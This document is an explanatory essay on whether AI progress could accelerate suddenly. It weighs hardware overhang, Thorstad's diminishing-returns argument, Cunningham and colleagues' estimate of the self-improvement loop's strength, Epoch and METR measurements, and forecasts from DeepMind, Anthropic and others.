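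So far, methods and hardware have advanced together, and companies have been using new hardware nearly as fast as they could buy it. 一色 (2026), in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック*, gives cautious estimates of yearly growth from *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Google DeepMind's report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level: 1.5 times for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 times for investment and 3 times for the efficiency of algorithms. Multiplied together, they make *effective compute* grow about tenfold a year.

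The two kinds of progress may even depend on each other. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss evidence that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. They illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T, in this formula only, is the computing power used for training. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing. Raising T to 100 brings capability to 10,000. If capability worked this way, a much better algorithm would not help until more computing power was available. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers look for methods suited to large computers because they expect to have them. In that case, they might have found different methods if hardware had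 stopped improving.

One kind of overhang remains even if methods and hardware advance together, because training a model takes much more computation than running it. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as writing does, so computers that train a model on ten trillion tokens in three months could write about thirty trillion in the next three, if memory didn't slow them down. That is enough for nearly 40,000 copies, each writing 100 tokens a second without a break. A model trained this way would have thousands of copies from the start, whereas Sandberg expected an early AI to leave little computing power for extra copies.

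### Diminishing returns

Fast learners could also make progress sudden by helping to design better learners, a loop that Good called an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a thorough case against this idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that they would then quickly improve themselves by several orders of magnitude.

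Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but each doubling took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He thinks the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so giving them to machines wouldn't remove it.

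If machines design their successors, the outcome depends heavily on whether the improvements shrink from one generation to the next. If every generation makes the next one 10 percent better, the machines are about a thousand times as good as the first design after 73 improvements. If each improvement is only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10 percent, then 9, then 8.1), they never become more than about 2.7 times as good as the first design.

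Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, as Amdahl's law implies. New chip factories and power plants take time to build, however clever their designers are. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and similar measures. The number of transistors on the best chips increased 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

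Thorstad also finds the philosophical arguments on the other side unconvincing. Chalmers claimed that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent designs, and supported this by comparing Turing with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the comparison equates intelligence with the ability to design machines, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

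These are good objections to an explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude, but much weaker objections to the claim that machines could reach human level soon. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. His chip example can also be read as evidence that more research can make up for falling productivity. Progress continued for more than forty years despite the eighteenfold fall in productivity, because companies kept putting in more research. A large number of AI workers would also supply more research, though whether they could supply enough is a quantitative question.

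### The strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate those numbers in September 2026. They call progress a *self-sustaining acceleration* if AI systems would keep speeding it up even after companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines improve.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

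r × x × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. The gain in research effort from one more ECI point is x, and c is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms. These are the values they use:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the efficiency of algorithms | 3 times a year | Studies of language-model training |
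| Growth in research effort | 3 times a year | Growth in staff and in chips |
| Return to research (r) | 1 | ln 3 / ln 3 |
| Response of the index (c) | 6.5 | Scores of models trained with different amounts of computation |
| Gain needed per ECI point (x) | 15% | 1 / 6.5 |
| Estimated actual gain per ECI point | 9% | A fourfold gain spread over 16 points |

If c is 6.5, ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points to the index. The last row compares two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI tools had no clear effect on programmers' speed. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become almost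 twelve times as productive.

With these values, r × x × c is about 0.56. A one-point improvement leads to research that adds another 0.56 points, which leads to 0.32 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. So feedback can more than double the effect of new researchers and chips, but progress slows if no new researchers or chips are added.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. They cite a survey by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those figures would lower the estimate to between 2 and 4 percent per point. But they also list a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, instead of threefold, when every stage of development is counted. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, r is about 2.1 and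 the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent.

The average also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to 17 percent per point. There are signs that the use of AI for research has recently risen steeply. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on AI goes from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. This spending reflects how much researchers use the tools, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries.

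In a July note for METR (2026) on an earlier version of the paper, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Speeding up AI research is also different from speeding up everything else. Machines may get very good at tasks that a program can check quickly, such as making training code run faster, without getting better at judging which research is worth doing. Some of these gains have a fixed limit. Code that already runs at half its maximum possible speed can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and then the other parts limit further progress.

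In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), machines take over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. This result is much more dramatic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper Basil Halperin also worked on, but the two are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the loop is today, while Davidson and colleagues start from full automation of software research and include the money that better AI earns, which pays for more research.

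### The measured pace

If fast learners were already making progress explosive, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index should be rising faster and faster. Instead, its growth sped up once and then stayed fairly steady. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

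This is also about what we would expect from the growth in inputs. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and each tenfold increase adds 15 points, the index should rise by 15 points a year. The figures agree partly because Cunningham and colleagues estimated the 15 points from the same index. Still, the rise has no large unexplained part that would suggest a runaway loop.

The growth in METR's time horizons looks more dramatic. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months. Thorstad had challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. The time horizon is the best candidate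 so far, although the length of a task is not the same as the intelligence it requires.

But METR's measure no longer works well for the most capable models. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If horizons began to grow much faster above that level, METR could not detect it with these tasks.

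Anthropic can observe the loop in its own work. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying short snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write whole files. But in September 2026, the company reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI development. This is a self-assessment and doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration, but Anthropic has little obvious reason to understate how useful its product is.

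### Human text and the systems' own trials

The argument is about learning from experience, but none of these measurements separates what models learned by trial and error from what they learned from human text. The index began to rise faster in the year OpenAI released o1, the first well-known language model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. This timing suggests that trial and error may have contributed to the gain, but companies were also adding computing power and better data, so it can't show how much.

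Nobody outside the companies can work out the split. Cunningham and colleagues report that there are hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data, and that most results on how reinforcement learning scales are unpublished. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web pages and expensive new training material.

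Even with complete records, we might not be able to tell how much of a system's skill came from practice and how much from human examples. AlphaProof generated about 99.9 percent of its proofs itself, but the human proofs it started with may have been what made the practice productive. If so, its skill depended on the two in combination and can't be divided into a share for each.

According to Exame's *DeepMind traça os quatro caminhos da IA rumo à superinteligência* (2026), *From AGI to ASI* predicts that high-quality text will run out this decade. After that, progress will probably depend more on what AI systems can find out for themselves.

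### Forecasts

Published forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because they predict different events. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Cunningham and colleagues, who report both forecasts, distinguish the ability to automate research from a lasting acceleration, so Clark and the superforecasters could both be right.

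Google DeepMind's researchers avoid giving a date in *From AGI to ASI*. 一色 reports that the paper considers it most likely, though with low confidence, that progress will either stall before human level or continue fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence. The paper doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. It also considers a scenario in which models stop improving at human level while effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. A company that could run a thousand such systems at first could then run a hundred million five years later.

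Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind developed this idea in an essay in November 2026. According to the summary in *Что будет после AGI* (2026), the number of available agents could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold in a decade, even allowing for physical and economic limits. A task that needs $1 billion of computing today might need $1,000 of it in ten years. Genewein thinks that more copies and more speed might be enough for some forms of superintelligence, but that they don't guarantee all the necessary abilities, and that large groups of agents spend some of their effort on coordination.

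His four routes beyond human level are larger models, new methods, groups of agents and self-improvement. His example of self-improvement through data is AlphaZero. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* reports that the figures extend past trends and are not firm predictions, and that self-improvement can stall where there is no reliable way to evaluate the results. AlphaZero did not have that problem because the rules of the game determine who won.

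*A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as expecting AGI "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year". He also thinks it may first require one or two more big breakthroughs in areas such as continual learning and better memory. His forecast may therefore depend on discoveries nobody has made yet, unlike Genewein's figures, which are based on trends that have already lasted for years.

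If continual learning is one of the missing pieces, it is the closest current example of the late discovery that Shulman and Sandberg described. Companies already run huge numbers of copies of their models, and those copies encounter far more every day than their weights retain. A method that let the copies keep and pool what they learn could spread to all of them in the next software update, on hardware the companies already own. But the methods published so far, such as Behrouz and colleagues' sleep phases, only partly solve the problem. If progress continues through partial solutions, the improvement will be spread over years, as Hanson would expect.
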